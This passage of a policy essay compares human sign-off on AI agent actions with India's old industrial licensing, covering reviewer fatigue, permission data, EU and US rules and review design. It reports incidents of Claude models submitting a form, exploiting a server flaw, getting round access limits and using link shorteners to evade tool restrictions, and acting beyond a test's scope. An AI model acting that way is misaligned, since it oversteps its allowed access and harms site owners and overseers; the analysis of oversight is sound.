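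The 97 percent figure has the same weakness as Hazari's success rates. It could mean that users approved requests without reading them, or that nearly all the requests were harmless. The rejected plans show that users sometimes refuse, but they may do so simply because they want the work done differently.

A test with requests known to be dangerous avoids this problem. Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, one request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. Testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

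An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have blocked just under 90 percent. Anthropic now uses the automated check by default for many customers but still advises people to review high-stakes changes to the live systems a business runs on.

These results probably understate how careful people are when they have something to lose, because the testers were not working on their own projects. The decline over a session may also be partly because the testers who reached 50 requests were the ones who clicked fastest. And Anthropic had a commercial reason to show that its automated check worked. Even so, reviewers could catch three times the 13.6 percent of dangerous requests caught here and still miss most of them.

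Suppose 10 of the 10,000 daily purchases are harmful, and orders that nobody reviews go through. The five reviewers would see about one harmful order a day. At the testers' rate, they would stop about one every six days, and about 60 would go through in that time. Full-time reviewers might be more careful than programmers eager to get on with their work, but at two minutes an order they would review their 50th request within two hours.

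Many users also avoided permission requests. By June 2026, 62 percent of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell (typed) commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Indian firms could not legally opt out of licensing in this way. Users who can turn off the checks have little reason to compete for approvals, but they also lose the protection the checks provide.

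Governments have the same difficulty when they rely on people to check algorithms. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022) surveys 41 such policies and finds that people are generally unable to do what the policies expect of them. Green also argues that the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm.

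Green would instead require an agency to justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public would review the justification before the agency could adopt the algorithm. One careful decision would replace thousands of quick ones, but it would be worth far more to the vendor than any of them, so the vendor would have more reason to lobby. A remedy for careless approval could therefore bring back some of the conditions that produced rents in India, though public review would make secret favors harder.

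*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests cannot easily check whether oversight is effective. An inspector can confirm that a reviewer exists and has a button to stop the system, but it is harder to tell whether the reviewer relies on the system too much, especially when nobody knows what the right decision would have been.

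The evidence on human approval of AI actions mostly suggests that reviewers approve too much, while Indian applicants complained of officials who refused or delayed. An approval that almost everyone gets immediately creates almost no rent, but it also provides little protection.

### What sign-off might have prevented

People have a poor record as reviewers, which is a good reason not to ask them to approve every AI action but a weaker reason not to ask them about a few serious ones. Some recent incidents show why a company might want people to approve those.

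Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, described actions its model Claude took on real websites. Claude submitted a sensitive form it should not have, and used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. It also got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its own web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to American federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic said the real-world impact was minimal.

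The form is the strongest case for sign-off. A form sent to a government agency can be hard to take back, and an agent may submit only a few forms in an hour while reading hundreds of pages, so a person could review each submission without slowing the reading much. Sign-off might not have helped with the shortened links, because a request to open one looks ordinary. A reviewer would have needed to know where the link led and that the agent's tool was not supposed to go there.

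Some incidents have been more serious. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran 43 tests in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of them, the model took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the usual safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks were off. The tests therefore don't show how often this would happen in ordinary use, but they are good evidence that an agent can go well beyond its task.

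*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations after the website incidents. A ban like this also stops harmless uses. Indian licensing looks costly partly because the alternative was to let firms build and import freely. Requiring human approval of AI actions is the more permissive rule when the alternative is a ban.

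An automated check can sometimes do the job of a human approver. Anthropic says one such check stopped an agent from publishing an internal report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to a company drive had failed. Anthropic says the same check also stopped an agent that was about to shut down training jobs running on hundreds of chips. These cases support having a check before serious actions, but not necessarily a human one.

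The value of a human check depends on the size of the harm as well as the reviewer's skill. Suppose one form in 1,000 is harmful, each harmful form costs $5,000, and a review costs $2. A reviewer who catches 13.6 percent of the harmful forms saves about 68 cents per form reviewed, which is less than the review costs. If each harmful form costs $500,000, the same reviewer saves $68 per form, far more than the review costs.

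### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires human approval in advance in only one narrow case, though it is sometimes described as requiring a human in the loop. Article 14 requires high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, lending and policing, to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people in charge must be able to disregard or reverse the system's output and stop the system safely. A bank could meet these requirements without an employee approving each decision before it took effect.

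The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The law exempts some police, border, migration and asylum work.

Under Article 14, overseers should also be able to remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Green and the Claude Code study both found this problem, but being aware of a bias does not necessarily stop it. The testers might well have agreed, if asked, that people approve too many requests without checking them properly.

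The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act and postponed the date when Article 14 takes effect, but did not change the article's wording. Its amendments skip from Article 11 to Article 17. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. By October only one of the technical standards meant to help companies comply had come out, and it covered quality management. European law therefore provides no evidence yet of how mandatory oversight works in practice.

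### Approving a model instead of an action

A government can also require approval before a company releases an AI model. One decision covers everything customers later do with the model, so the assessor can spend weeks on it and approval fatigue is less of a problem. But a release approval resembles an Indian industrial license more closely than a company's own sign-off does.

| | Industrial license, mid-1960s | Company's sign-off on an agent's action | Government approval of a model release |
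|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Officials in Delhi | Usually the company's own employee | An official or an outside assessor |
| Other routes | Almost none | An employee can do the task | Few, apart from releasing it abroad |
| What limits approvals | Plan targets, then foreign exchange | Reviewers' time | Safety standards and assessors' time |
| Decisions | Over 1,000 a year | Possibly thousands a day | Perhaps dozens a year |
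| Who gains from a refusal | Established producers | Usually nobody outside the company | Rival AI companies |

On 1 March 2024, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issued an advisory telling online platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering under-tested or unreliable AI models to Indian users. The advisory did not define "unreliable" or explain how to apply for permission. After startups objected, a minister said it was aimed at large platforms. On 15 March the ministry replaced it with an advisory that dropped the permission requirement and relied on labels and warnings instead.

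The advisory did not last long enough to create measurable rents. But it had several features of the old licensing system, including a vague test, no clear procedure and wide discretion. If the ministry had enforced it, companies with staff in Delhi would probably have found it easier to learn what "unreliable" meant.

Three proposals in the US Congress are more detailed, though none is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the commerce secretary block any release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards.

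The SAFE AI Act would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office that tests AI models, require companies to keep "specified levels of meaningful human oversight" when they use AI internally. Hashim and colleagues think this could amount to a power to ban fully automated AI research. India's experience raises the questions of who would set those levels and whether they would be the same for every company. If CAISI could set them company by company, each company would have a reason to lobby for a lighter requirement than its rivals'.

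Release approvals can become scarce if the office that gives them is too small. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on one proposed framework, says a release requirement would have force only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with every major release. Understaffing would weaken the requirement if developers could release a model before CAISI finished testing it. If they had to wait, it would create a queue, and a place near the front could be worth millions of dollars.

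Suppose a new AI model would earn $100 million a month in profit and the queue for approval is three months long. Its developer would gain up to $300 million by going first, and its rivals would gain from keeping it waiting. If the office reviewed submissions in order, a company could slow its rivals by submitting many versions of its own models. It couldn't easily shut them out by hoarding unused approvals, since approving one model does not fill a national target. There are only about five leading developers, so the government could probably afford enough assessors to prevent a long queue, and hiring them would cost far less than the delays.

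### Design choices and the Indian record

Nobody seems to have tested whether the safeguards that Indian licensing lacked would improve AI approvals. The judgments here are extrapolations from how Indian offices worked and from the evidence on careless reviewers.

Limiting which actions need approval probably matters most, because it reduces both queues and fatigue. Hazari's proposed exemption limit would have eliminated most license applications while keeping most investment under licensing. Purchases may follow a similar pattern. If the company in the earlier example required sign-off only for the riskiest 1,000 of its 10,000 daily orders, its five reviewers could read all 1,000. But an agent or its user could split a $10,000 order into ten orders of $1,000 to stay below a limit, so the rule would have to count related orders together.

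A review deadline helps only if it cannot be pushed back repeatedly, as India's three-month limit for licenses could, and if the rule says what happens when it passes. If reviewers ask for more information, the clock should pause until the applicant answers, then resume rather than restart. Treating silence as approval would let through all 8,800 orders the reviewers left unread, while treating it as refusal would block them all. A sensible rule might let an order for office paper go ahead after a day without a reply but send an overdue request to delete a database to a second reviewer.

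Written reasons would make it possible to compare decisions, which Hazari could not do properly with the Indian files. But if writing a reason adds a minute to each review, the five reviewers can handle only 800 orders a day instead of 1,200. It therefore makes sense to require reasons for refusals and for approvals of high-risk actions, but not for routine approvals.

The 1951 Act gave the central government the final word in some disputes. A right of appeal would protect applicants from unfair refusals, but it would do much less about careless approvals, because an applicant who gets what it wants has no reason to appeal. The person harmed by a careless approval is often an outsider, such as the owner of a website where an agent submitted a form, and would need a separate way to complain.

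Having several approvers who can each give the same permission should make it harder to demand bribes, because an applicant who is asked for money can go to another approver. Delhi's many offices did not have this effect, because none could give another's permission.

An agent that can choose its reviewer, or try again after a refusal, may eventually find a careless one. Suppose each of five reviewers independently approves 10 percent of harmful requests. A harmful request has a 10 percent chance of passing if it goes to one reviewer, but a 41 percent chance if the agent can ask all five in turn. A company can prevent this by assigning reviewers at random and making a refusal binding unless the agent appeals.

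Requiring two approvals has the opposite effect. If the reviewers' mistakes are independent, only 1 percent of harmful requests get past both. This supports the EU's rule for biometric matches, although two tired reviewers will often miss the same things. Requiring two approvals also lets either reviewer hold up a request, so it is best kept for actions where a mistake would do serious harm.

With published logs, people could have answered many questions about Indian licensing long before Hazari went through the files. A log of AI approvals should include pending requests to avoid understating delays. It should also cover exemptions, since lobbying may change which actions need approval.

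Full publication has drawbacks, however. Anthropic did not name the organizations in its October report, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and detailed purchase logs could help competitors as much as auditors. A company or agency could instead publish totals and let an independent auditor see the individual entries.

An auditor cannot tell from logs alone whether reviewers are paying attention, because a 97 percent approval rate is consistent with both careful and careless review. The auditor could find out by occasionally adding a harmless imitation of a dangerous request, as in the Claude Code study, and counting how often reviewers stop it. If they rarely do, the company should not count their approval as a safeguard.
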